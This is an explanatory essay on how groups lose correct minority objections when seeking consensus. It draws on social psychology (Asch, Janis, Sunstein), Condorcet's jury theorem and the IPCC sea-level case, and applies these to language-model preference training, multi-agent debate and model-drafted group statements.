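# Consensus-seeking and the loss of minority objections in human groups and language models

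## Terms, and four ways an objection can disappear

Consensus is a result that all or nearly all members of a group accept, not just one that wins a vote. Juries, boards, scientific panels and committees of neighbours often aim for it, partly because people carry out a decision more willingly when they have agreed to it. But reaching consensus may require someone to drop an objection, and occasionally that objection was right. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the mid-twentieth century. The question now also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers have several models debate a problem, use models to write statements on behalf of groups of people, and train models on the combined judgements of many raters.

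A minority view is one held by fewer members of a group than the leading view. "Minority" here refers only to how many members hold the view, not to ethnic or social minorities. Correct dissent is a minority view that is right by a standard independent of the group, such as a proof, a test or a later outcome.

### One committee, one decision

In an invented example, a committee of five runs a block of flats. A contractor has offered to build a garden on the flat roof, and the committee must accept or decline. Four members like the idea. The fifth, Joan, has read the quotation closely. It lists the soil at its dry weight, 120 kilograms per square metre. Soaked with rain, it would weigh about 180, and the roof can bear only 150. Joan is right, but her objection can disappear in four ways.

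She may never voice her objection. The others are already discussing benches, and she assumes that somebody must have checked. *Group Cognition* (Levine and Smith, 2013), a review of research on how groups think and decide, lists social motives that could sway her either way. She might speak up to impress the others with what she knows, or stay silent to preserve harmony. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and pass over what only one member knows. The psychologist Maier (1967) noted in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* that a group can fall short of a solution even when its members have the essential ingredients.

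Joan may also voice her objection and then withdraw it. The chair replies that the contractor has built forty of these gardens, two others say they trust him, and Joan says she is probably worrying about nothing. If she changed her answer because the others had given a different one, psychologists call it conformity. Levine and Smith give four reasons why a larger faction tends to prevail. First, it has more arguments and takes more of the speaking time. Second, it has more power to reward and punish. Third, people in a minority feel insecure because they judge their opinions partly by comparing them with other people's. Fourth, a group that wants to reach agreement is already closer to agreement on the larger faction's terms. Of these, only the arguments bear directly on how much the wet soil weighs. Still, a withdrawal is not always a loss. If somebody had shown Joan that the quotation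 gave the wet weight as 140, she would have been right to drop the matter.

If Joan holds out, the committee may outvote her, four to one. Everybody has heard her objection, but it has no effect on the result, because a vote counts how many people hold a view, not their reasons for it. A unanimity rule would have given her a veto, but would probably also have increased the pressure on her to withdraw her objection.

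The last place the objection can disappear is the written result. The secretary writes in the minutes, "The committee agreed to accept the offer." Next year's committee and the residents who must approve the spending will see only this sentence. Such an omission can undo a discussion that went well. Suppose the committee had listened to Joan and accepted the offer on condition that an engineer first check the wet weight. If the minutes leave out that condition, the contractor may start work without the check.

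Someone who has only the minutes can't tell which of these happened. A recording of the meeting would show the withdrawal, and a count of hands would show the vote. Silence leaves no trace unless someone asked Joan for her opinion beforehand, so an experimenter who wants to measure how often objections go unspoken has to find out what each member thinks before the discussion starts.

### Public agreement and private acceptance

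When Joan says that she is probably worrying about nothing, she may or may not mean it. Psychologists distinguish compliance, in which a person goes along in public but keeps her own opinion, from internalisation, in which she comes to share the group's opinion. A secret ballot or a quiet word afterwards might bring out Joan's objection if she has only complied, but not if she has internalised the group's opinion, because then nobody on the committee still objects.

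The distinction also affects how strong the agreement is as evidence. Levine and Smith observe that a person takes others' agreement as confirmation only if she thinks they have internalised the view. Four people nodding in favour of the roof garden might be one enthusiast and three people who each took the others' nods for conviction.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

An engineer can settle Joan's objection. Another member, Piet, has a different kind of objection. He likes gardens well enough, but thinks the money should go first to neighbours who have fallen behind with their service charges. No measurement will show that he is right. Even if questions of value have true answers, as some philosophers hold, the committee has no agreed test for finding them. If the other four weigh his point and still prefer the garden, no later event could show that they were wrong.

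Piet can still have a grievance, because minutes recording that the committee "agreed" give the residents a false picture of what its members wanted. His complaint is about representation, and an honest account of the disagreement would largely resolve it, even if the garden goes ahead. Recording Joan's objection would help her much less, since it does not make the roof any stronger. "Correct dissent" therefore clearly applies to objections like hers, but it is doubtful whether it applies to objections like his.

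The psychologist Patrick Laughlin drew a related line in 1980, between intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and judgemental tasks, which do not. As Levine and Smith report, Laughlin and a colleague later set out what it takes to demonstrate an answer to a group:

- the members agree on a system for working it out, such as arithmetic
- they have enough information to apply it
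- at least one member knows the answer, and is able and willing to show it to the rest
- the rest can recognise a correct answer when they see one

Two of these conditions concern the people more than the problem. Joan's point rests on simple arithmetic, but it won't persuade the group if she is shy or if nobody else can follow a load calculation.

On tasks that easily meet the conditions, such as algebra problems, a group usually adopts the right answer if one member has it, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". When the right answer is less obvious once stated, as with vocabulary or general knowledge, it generally needs two supporters. On judgemental tasks, the group usually adopts the majority's view ("majority wins").

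Most tasks lie between the extremes. A psychology textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a 1977 experiment in which groups imagined being stranded on the moon and chose which equipment to carry back to base. Experts on living in space then judged the quality of the choices. Nobody in the groups could prove an answer correct, but the experts' judgments provided an outside standard.

Jury trials show that Laughlin's distinction is different from the one between fact and value. Whether the defendant did it is a question of fact, but jurors often cannot demonstrate the answer to one another with the evidence they have. The task therefore behaves like a judgemental one, and the larger faction tends to win. A lone juror can be correct and have no way to show it until, say, a laboratory test years later. The loss of correct dissent is hardest to notice in cases like this.

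Many objections mix the two kinds. Piet's view about the hardship money may rest partly on a belief that thirty households are in arrears, which can be checked against the accounts. It helps to split such an objection and ask what would count as getting each part wrong.

### How people's preferences shape a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of writing. To write, it predicts a piece, adds it to the text and repeats. At this stage of training, it tends to continue from questions rather than answer them. The researcher Nathan Lambert's online textbook on preference training, the RLHF Book, gives an example. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at this stage, continued the words "The president of the united states in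 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

That further training usually includes preference training, which relies on people's opinions of the model's answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to requests, and the team trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then judged the model's own answers.

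In the simplest form of judging, a person sees one request and two answers and picks the better answer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers ask for comparisons because people score single answers inconsistently. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the team split each ranking into pairs. Lambert also points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

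Lambert notes that the answer chosen in a comparison is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Some rating screens let people indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce this to a choice of one or the other before training. Many requests also have no right answer. For example, in a lecture accompanying the book, Lambert shows the audience poems by two models about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better.

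People cannot judge every answer that the training process will produce, so the developers build a substitute, the reward model. They modify a language model to output a single number for any answer, then adjust its parameters so that, in each pair of answers, the one the rater preferred tends to get the higher number. The usual formula for this step has well-documented problems, according to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

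In the last stage, the main model answers a fresh set of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what people think, so a model optimized too hard for it ends up giving answers that score well but are not good. To limit this, the OpenAI team added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Raters' habits also affect how the trained model answers. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and suspected this was because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

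Developers have since varied this method. Some train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains. In mathematics and programming, developers often replace opinion with a check against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, where no such check exists, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer practice in which a model grades each answer against written criteria. Developers still use human comparisons too. Anthropic engages workers for "preference selection", according to the system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other models.

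Laughlin's distinction applies quite well to training. When a program checks the answer, a correct solution is rewarded even if most raters would have picked another, but when the reward comes from ratings, it depends on how many raters favor the answer, and this is as true of factual claims as of tone.

### Where the losses could occur in systems with language models

An agent is a language model that acts as a member of a group or carries out a task. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and usually vote. An agent might have a document that the others lack and leave the decisive line out of its message. It might start with the right answer and abandon it after reading the others' answers, or keep the right answer and lose the vote. The person who asked the question may also receive only the final answer, with no sign that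 the agents disagreed.

The comparison with a committee fails in two ways. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the group may have no objector to begin with, which is a different problem from losing one. Private acceptance is also hard to define for an agent, because a debate does not change the model's parameters. In a new conversation without the other agents' messages, the agent will tend to return to its original answer, even if good arguments had changed it.

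A group statement is a text written on behalf of a group for its members to endorse. When a model drafts one, the obvious danger is that it will omit an objection, because it might read a hundred opinions and have room for only five points. The objection can also be lost in the other three ways. The question may give members no chance to raise the objection. A member may endorse a smoothly worded draft that lacks her point, which comes close to withdrawing it. If members vote on several drafts, the one containing the objection can lose.

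In preference training, the objectors are raters, who seldom meet. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so there was no second rater who could disagree. They also chose contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. Withdrawal is probably rarer than in a committee, though these contractors shared a chat room where researchers answered their questions, and a doubtful rater could defer to the reply. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When their choices conflict, they push the reward model's scores in opposite directions, and the scores tend to follow the more common choice. The model gives each answer a single number, which doesn't show whether raters disagreed.

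Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average preference is always the right target. For text that particularly affects a minority group, in the social sense, they suggested giving more weight to raters from that group. Their concern, like Piet's, is about who gets represented. Joan's kind of complaint can arise from the same ratings. Suppose four people compare two answers about roof gardens, and only one notices that the better-written answer uses the weight of dry soil. If the other three choose that answer, training on the ratings would favour the wrong figure.

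## Three views of what consensus does to dissent

People who study group decisions disagree about how many correct objections groups lose when they seek consensus. Some think the wish to agree suppresses knowledge. Others blame poor procedure and believe that a good procedure incorporates objections into the agreement. Still others accept that groups lose objections but point out that most of those objections were mistaken.

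### Seeking agreement loses knowledge

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) argued that if everyone but one person shared an opinion, they would have no more right to silence that person than he would have to silence them. He thought silencing an opinion mainly harms the people who disagree with it. If the opinion is right, they lose a chance to correct an error, and if it is wrong, they lose the firmer grasp of the truth that comes from defending it. Mill thought it more common for each side to hold part of the truth, in which case only the unpopular opinion can supply what the popular one lacks.

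Mill accepted the objection that people have to act on beliefs that may be wrong. But he distinguished between relying on a belief because nobody has managed to refute it and assuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from trying. The roof committee can reasonably trust the contractor's figures once somebody has looked for a fault in them and found none. If the chair cuts Joan off because the figures seem obviously fine, the committee is relying only on its own confidence.

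Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow, and counted that as progress. But he wanted people to hear objections from someone who believes them, since an opponent's summary will not do them justice. He also thought that on open political questions, the minority opinion deserves special encouragement because it represents neglected interests. This defence covers Piet, who wants the money to go to neighbours in arrears.

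Mill was writing mainly about laws and public hostility, but nobody threatens Joan. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain how a friendly group can lose objections. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which a small force of American-backed Cuban exiles failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, put strong objections in a memorandum but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. Senator William Fulbright did speak against the plan, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions. Secretary of State Dean Rusk knew that three officials outside the group objected but did not pass this on. At the crucial meeting, Kennedy asked the members one by one for their vote and left out Schlesinger.

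Janis used "groupthink" for the state in which a close-knit group wants agreement so much that it stops assessing the alternatives realistically. He thought this happened because members internalise a norm of loyalty and soften their criticism even in their own thinking, not because they fear punishment. In his account, the danger is greater in closer groups.

Tests have given that last claim little support. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, points out that Janis relied on case studies. Almost any failed decision had a doubter somewhere, so an author who starts from famous failures is likely to find suppressed doubts. Janis did compare the failures with two successes, but he knew those outcomes too. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 predictions of the theory on groups role-playing an invented decision. Two held up, and seven of the other relationships ran significantly in the opposite direction.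 Aldag also cites research in which closer groups censored themselves less and dissented more, perhaps because people object more easily among friends. Declassified papers and memoirs have since suggested that Kennedy was preoccupied with the political damage of cancelling the invasion. Schlesinger's regret at his own silence remains good evidence that such silence occurs, but the cause Janis proposed is doubtful.

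The argument in *Group Judgments*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2004), applies even to groups that are not close-knit. He gives two reasons why people in a discussion withhold what they know: they take the others' statements as information, or they fear disapproval. Taking others' statements as information can mislead a group even when everyone behaves sensibly, through what economists call a cascade. Suppose the committee speaks in turn. The treasurer has a vague impression that the roof is strong enough and says so. The next member is slightly worried, but assumes that the treasurer has checked, and agrees. The third hears two people in favour and drops her own doubt. By Joan's turn, three people have endorsed the roof because of one vague impression.

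Sunstein supports his argument with two official inquiries that, like Janis, started from a failure and looked for its causes. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 found that dissenting opinions did not easily move up NASA's hierarchy. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the CIA had assumed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and had neglected its own methods for challenging such assumptions.

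One of Sunstein's alternatives is to skip the discussion and average people's separate estimates. At an English fair, 797 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Averaging works when errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out, so it wouldn't have helped Joan. If four members put the soil at 120 kilograms per square metre and she puts it at 180, the wrong average of 132 falls under the roof's limit of 150. Sunstein has higher hopes for information markets, in which people bet on an outcome. A market would give Joan a reason to reveal what she knows, because she could profit from it.

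The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued since the 1980s that dissent helps a group even when the dissenter is wrong. She found that people concentrate on an answer when it comes from a majority, but look at the problem afresh when it comes from a minority. In one experiment, people searched for words in strings of letters after learning that some others had first noticed a word spelt backwards. Those who thought most of the others had done so searched mainly backwards. Those who thought only one person had done so searched in both directions and found more words. If Nemeth is right, counting only the lost objections that were correct underestimates what a group loses when dissent disappears.

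The philosopher Miriam Solomon has applied this line of thought to science. In her 2001 book *Social Empiricism*, she denied that consensus is an aim of science. She argued that it is better for scientists to stay divided while rival theories each explain something the others cannot, because agreement would end work on theories that are partly right. *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork* summarises her 2006 position as the claim that group deliberation harms science because it often involves groupthink and suppresses dissent. Her argument therefore depends partly on the research that Aldag criticises. *Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation* (2014) also objects that scientific specialties do not reach consensus by deliberating, so groupthink is more a danger for research teams than for whole fields.

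### The UN climate panel and the ice sheets

Some scientific bodies do deliberate until they agree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, and Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* describes how the panel's authority has come to depend on presenting a united view. Scientists and government representatives go through each summary for policymakers line by line. The rules allow formal minority reports, but dissenters rarely use them. In the foreword to the panel's first report in 1990, its co-chair admitted that the authors had not been able to accommodate "a minority of opinions".

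The 2007 summary projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. This range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Researchers had recently observed such acceleration in places, but their models could not reproduce it. The full report, IPCC (2007), found "no generally agreed basis for projection", particularly for West Antarctica. Outside its main table, the summary warned that the upper end of the range could be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in step with temperature. It did not rule out a larger rise, but gave no best estimate or upper limit.

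In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) objected that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus. In passages that the magazine Grist reprinted, they noted that the upper end of the range was lower than in the panel's 2001 report, although scientists had just learned that the ice was less predictable than they had thought. The panel could have asked experts for their individual estimates. The article also described how, from 1974, scientists projected damage to the ozone layer with models that nearly all left out certain chemical reactions. Some scientists were concerned about such gaps, but official assessments generally played them down until researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which the missing reactions turned out to explain. That concern fits the definition of correct dissent because later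 evidence supported it.

The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, with Alley and colleagues, defended the 2007 report in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called the criticism misleading and pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that readers notice the numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications. People were already citing the 59 centimetres as an unqualified maximum.

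Oppenheimer later co-wrote a study that complicates his own explanation. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved in the report for *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), and none of them mentioned pressure to reach consensus. West Antarctica was omitted mainly because of the new observations, and changes in the writing teams and chapters added to the problem. The climatologist Judith Curry, who reprinted parts of the study in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), saw no misconduct either, though she thought the omission was no use to policymakers. The interviews are not conclusive, because people who have internalised a norm of agreement might not experience it as pressure.

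The case therefore looks like a loss in the written result rather than silencing. The authors knew about the faster ice and discussed it, but they could not agree on how much it would add, so they left it out of the table. They could have printed the whole spread of estimates, as the same report did for another disputed quantity, the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases.

It is too early to say how far wrong the 2007 range was. The panel's 1996 report projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over thirty years, and the sea rose by 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The 1996 report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres, but other errors partly cancelled this out. So worries about the ice were well founded, but the agreed total was a good forecast.

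### A good procedure carries objections into the agreement

Kennedy's advisers also provide some evidence for a more hopeful view. Largely the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, after Kennedy had changed how the group worked, and Janis counts the outcome as a success. One comparison proves little, but it suggests that procedure can matter more than who is in the group or how much they want to agree.

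The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas built a theory of democracy on a related idea, most fully in his 1992 book *Between Facts and Norms*. He argued that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a reasoned discussion. In such a discussion, anyone with something relevant to say must be able to take part, everyone must have an equal chance to speak, and they must mean what they say. Nobody may agree because of a threat or a reward, so only the better argument changes minds. By this standard, a committee that accepts the garden because Joan got tired of arguing has not reached a reasoned agreement. The same is true if each side accepts it for its own reasons. Habermas called that a compromise, and reserved "consensus" for agreement in which the same reasons convince everyone.

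Real groups run out of time, so Habermas accepted majority votes, but he treated a vote as a pause in a continuing argument. The outvoted members let the decision go ahead without having to declare their opinion wrong, and they can still try to win the others over later with better reasons. If Joan is to do so next year, the new committee has to know what her objection was, which it can't learn from minutes that record only that "the committee agreed".

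Peter (2016), in *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy*, notes that more recent theorists of deliberation leave room for lasting dissent and for voting. The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed in 2006 that groups should often aim for agreement about what is in dispute, which they called meta-consensus. It has three parts, and the roof committee could achieve all of them without agreeing on the garden. The members could accept that a garden and help for neighbours in arrears are both legitimate aims. They could accept that Joan's claim about wet soil is credible, even if they doubt it. And they could agree on the options: accept the offer, decline it, or accept it on condition that an engineer checks the weight. The final vote might still be four to one, but the others would have acknowledged Piet's priorities, and Joan's objection would have shaped one of the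 options.

Habermas describes what a good discussion would be like, but not why people would behave that way. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered a partial answer in 2011. They argued that human reasoning evolved for persuading other people and judging their arguments, rather than for solitary reflection. People produce one-sided and rather lazy arguments for their own opinions, but are more demanding of arguments meant to convince them. In a group that disagrees and wants the right answer, these habits complement each other, because each side looks for the faults the other has missed. When everybody already agrees, nobody looks for faults, and discussion only adds reasons for the shared opinion. Mercier and Sperber therefore agree with Mill that a group needs opponents, but they are more confident that a good argument will win once someone makes it.

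Supporters of discussion also reject Sunstein's preference for averages and markets. According to *Collective Intelligence*, adding up individual opinions is a poor substitute for reasoned group opinion except in limited circumstances. Joan's neighbours can't learn from an average why her number differs from theirs.

This view is hard to test while "good procedure" remains vague. Every real discussion falls short of Habermas's conditions, so a supporter can always blame a lost objection on some flaw in the meeting. To test the view, its supporters would have to name a procedure in advance and predict that objections will survive it. Developers have begun to build such procedures into software. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that drafts statements for people with opposing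 opinions to endorse. But *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the system's design overrates agreement.

### The majority is usually right

The case for worrying less about lost dissent goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. In 1785 he considered a group choosing between two options, one of them correct, where members judge independently and each has the same probability of being right. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, restate his result that if this probability is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

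Take five members who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, five ways to choose which four, and one way for all five, so the probability is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

The group does better than any of its members, even though no member persuades another. With 101 such members, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

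Under the same assumptions, if both options were equally likely to be correct before the vote, the minority in a 3–2 vote has a 40% chance of being right. Either three members were right and two wrong, or two were right and three wrong, and the probabilities of these cases are in the ratio 0.6³ × 0.4² to 0.6² × 0.4³, or 0.6 to 0.4. After a 4–1 vote, the ratio is 0.6³ to 0.4³, or 0.216 to 0.064, so the lone dissenter has about a 23% chance of being right.

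| Vote | How often it occurs | Chance that the smaller side is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 57.6% | 40% |
| 4–1 | 33.6% | 23% |
| 5–0 | 8.8% | no smaller side (all five are wrong 12% of the time) |

So a group that gave way to every lone dissenter would be wrong about three times in four. Anyone who lists cases in which a dissenter turned out to be right, as Janis and the official inquiries did, should weigh them against the more numerous unreported cases in which the dissenter was wrong.

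The table also shows that these five members agree from the start less than 9% of the time. In every other case, a group that insists on consensus has to wait until somebody changes position, whether for a good reason or a bad one. Majority voting avoids this and seems to sacrifice little accuracy. Hastie and Kameda, in *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, compared nine ways of reaching a group decision in a computer simulation. Majority and plurality rules performed about as well as much more laborious methods, such as averaging every member's judgement of each option. A study with human participants confirmed the main results.

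But even on Condorcet's assumptions, correct dissent is common. Across the cases in the table, a correct minority loses the vote in about 31% of all decisions, while all five members are wrong in only 1%. So when the group decides wrongly, at least one member almost always had the right answer. And a 23% chance of being right can be enough reason to check before acting. If Joan is right, the roof may give way, and an engineer's visit costs little by comparison.

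The result also changes when the members are not equally reliable. Suppose that having read the quotation makes Joan right 95% of the time on such a question, while the others stay at 60%. If she is alone against four, the chance that she is right is about 79%. A count of hands misses this because it leaves out how reliable each member is. Condorcet's theorem works in reverse on a question where most people are more likely to be wrong than right. Five members who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time, and adding more such members lowers that percentage further.

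Independence matters most for groups that talk before they vote. Errors are correlated when members tend to make them on the same questions. Suppose the other four all rely on the contractor's word, so they are right together 60% of the time and wrong together otherwise, while Joan judges separately and is also right 60% of the time. The group always follows the four, so its accuracy falls from 68% to 60%. A 4–1 vote now amounts to one opinion against another, and the chance that Joan is right rises from 23% to 50%. Sunstein's cascades produce this dependence, and so can language models that make the same mistakes.

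Adding members to a group does not remove an error that they all share. If the documents everyone reads support the wrong answer in one case out of five, even a thousand careful readers will be right in no more than 80% of cases. Hulme reports that the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed three conditions in 2013 for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge: the parties apply common standards of evidence, different lines of evidence converge, and the parties come from diverse social backgrounds. The last two conditions make it less likely that everyone agrees because of the same mistake.

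### Where the views part

The views lead to different expectations on several questions, most of which researchers can test:

- Do people keep a correct minority answer, and can they persuade others? Sunstein's argument suggests that many will keep quiet, whereas Mercier and Sperber expect a sound argument to spread.
- Does discussion push a group further the way it already leans? If it does, votes taken after a discussion are weaker evidence than Condorcet's sums imply.
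- Do groups find out what only one member knows? Even a fair procedure cannot carry an objection that nobody has voiced.
- Do groups of language models give up correct answers? This depends on how they respond to one another's arguments, and on how many of their errors they share.
- Do group statements and summaries written by models keep minority objections? Habermas's idea of a vote as a break in the argument requires that they do.
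- What does pooling many raters' preferences do in training? The raters seldom talk, which spares them cascades but also means that a rater who has spotted an error can't explain it.
- Do pooled ratings lose correct minority judgements in practice? On Condorcet's assumptions the majority's choice is the better bet, but raters may share a weakness for well-written answers.
- Can anyone tell correct dissent from error at the time? If not, a group that protects dissent will mostly be protecting mistakes.
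- Can a group keep dissent in its decision and its written result at a reasonable cost? Mill, Habermas and Condorcet could all support a cheap method, since it would let the majority act without losing track of the objection.

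## Whether people keep a correct minority answer and can persuade others

A member who is right but outnumbered has to keep stating her answer after the others disagree, and then persuade them. Psychologists have mostly studied the two separately. Participants cannot argue with one another in experiments on keeping an answer, whereas they spend nearly all their time arguing in experiments on persuasion.

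### Asch's lines

The best-known experiments on whether people keep a correct answer when others disagree are those the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the early 1950s and described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Seven to nine male students, all but one of them working for Asch, sat in a classroom for what the experimenter called a test of visual judgement. He showed them one card with a single vertical line and another with three lines, and each student said aloud which of the three matched the first. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the students working for Asch all named the same wrong line. The real participant sat near the end of the row and heard most of their answers before giving his own.

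The 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds. About a quarter of them never gave it, while a few gave it nearly every time. Participants usually kept doing what they had done in the early rounds, whether that was holding out or giving in. Many people abandoned an answer they could see was right, but nearly two thirds of the answers were still correct, and Asch warned against drawing too pessimistic a conclusion.

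He interviewed everyone afterwards. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right, and some did not want to spoil his results. Many suspected that the rest were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. A few of those who held out had come to believe the majority was right, but kept reporting what they saw because they thought that was their job. A group can learn a lot from such people because their answers still reflect what they see, even when they no longer trust it.

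Participants were wrong 3.6% of the time when they faced one opponent, 13.6% with two, and 31.8% with three. Fifteen opponents had no more effect than three.

A single ally made far more difference. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, the participant's errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Asch found that errors also fell when the other dissenter chose a wrong line, to 9% if that line was further off than the majority's and by about a third if it was closer. Much of the majority's power therefore seems to come from its unanimity, which is part of the case for appointing a devil's advocate.

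Losing an ally could undo the benefit. In another version, a partner answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 participants stayed completely independent. When he then joined the majority, the participants' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when he left the room instead, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. If somebody on the roof committee first backs Joan and then changes his mind, she may be no better off than if he had kept quiet.

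### How well the result has held up

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments that used Asch's task, covering 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants followed the false majority 29% of the time, though individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. The average was 25% in the experiments that copied Asch's method most closely, which is lower than Asch's own result. Conformity was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group relative to the individual, and in the United States it had declined since the 1950s.

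A more recent test suggests that people still follow a wrong majority. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern and seated each with five confederates, who gave the wrong answer in six of ten rounds. Participants without a reward for accuracy followed them 33% of the time, ranging from 10% in one round to 47% in another. A second group earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer and followed the majority 25% of the time. A larger reward might have reduced the figure further.

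The same participants then answered five political questions aloud, with the confederates all saying yes in some sessions and all saying no in others. When the confederates said yes, 72% of participants said that trade unions should have more power, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and note that it is close to the result for lines, but the two numbers measure different things. Hardly anyone misjudges the lines when alone, so nearly all the errors are due to the group. The political figure compares people pushed toward yes with people pushed toward no, and nobody answered without pressure. The average movement away from what people would have said alone could therefore be about half as large.

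An older and smaller study did have such a comparison. In 1955, Richard Crutchfield asked people whether a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened. Of those who answered alone, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of those who had seen a false majority agree. This matters for Piet, the committee's other objector, because if members state their priorities one after another, the count may reflect who spoke first more than what they want.

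### Fitting in, or learning from others

Asch's participants may have yielded for either of the reasons Sunstein gives for silence. They may have feared disapproval, or they may have taken the others' answers as evidence. Experimenters have tried to separate these motives by letting people answer in private. In 14 of the experiments that Bond and Smith collected, participants believed that the majority would never learn their answer. Bond and Smith expected less conformity in these experiments but found no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that people yield mainly from fear of disapproval. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that such comparisons usually involve different people in the two conditions, which makes them less likely to detect a difference. Writing down an answer while everyone else speaks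 aloud is also odd, which may itself affect what participants do.

Paying people for correct answers can help show why they conform. People who yield only to fit in should conform less when a correct answer pays, while people who treat others' answers as evidence should rely on them more if they are unsure. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues that fits these predictions fairly well. Ninety participants had to identify figures they had seen, alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. The prospect of a $20 prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on an easy version of the task, but increased it on a hard version. In a later online study, 391 people answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer, and they agreed with the majority more often on questions that paid more. The Baron study was small for the number of conditions it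 compared, so the pattern is plausible but not firmly established.

Some of Asch's participants may even have had good reason to believe the majority. If people almost never misjudge these lines, seven people independently disagreeing with you is good evidence that you have misunderstood the task or have poor eyesight. But the seven may not have judged independently, and some participants suspected that they were following one another.

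### A clue that disappears for good reason

A calculation shows how little information one of Sunstein's cascades can rest on. Suppose some neighbours take turns saying which of two boilers, A or B, is more reliable. Each boiler is equally likely to be the better one at the start. Each neighbour has looked into the matter alone and has a private clue, which points to the better boiler two times in three. Mina speaks third. Her clue favours A, but the first two speakers both said B.

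A clue for B is twice as likely to turn up if B is better as if A is. So the first speaker's report moves the odds on B from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the second moves them to 4 to 1. Mina's own clue points the other way and halves them:

1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or odds of 2 to 1 in favour of B.

B has a two-thirds probability of being right, so Mina should say B. But she would also have said B if her clue had favoured B, so the fourth speaker learns nothing from her answer. He has his own clue and the same two reports she had, and the same calculation leads him to say B whatever his clue is. Everyone after him does the same, so a hundred people can agree on B on the evidence of only two clues.

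The first two clues are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine. A chain of agreement that begins with those two speakers is therefore wrong one time in five, however long it gets. If 101 neighbours had instead written down their clues before anyone spoke, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

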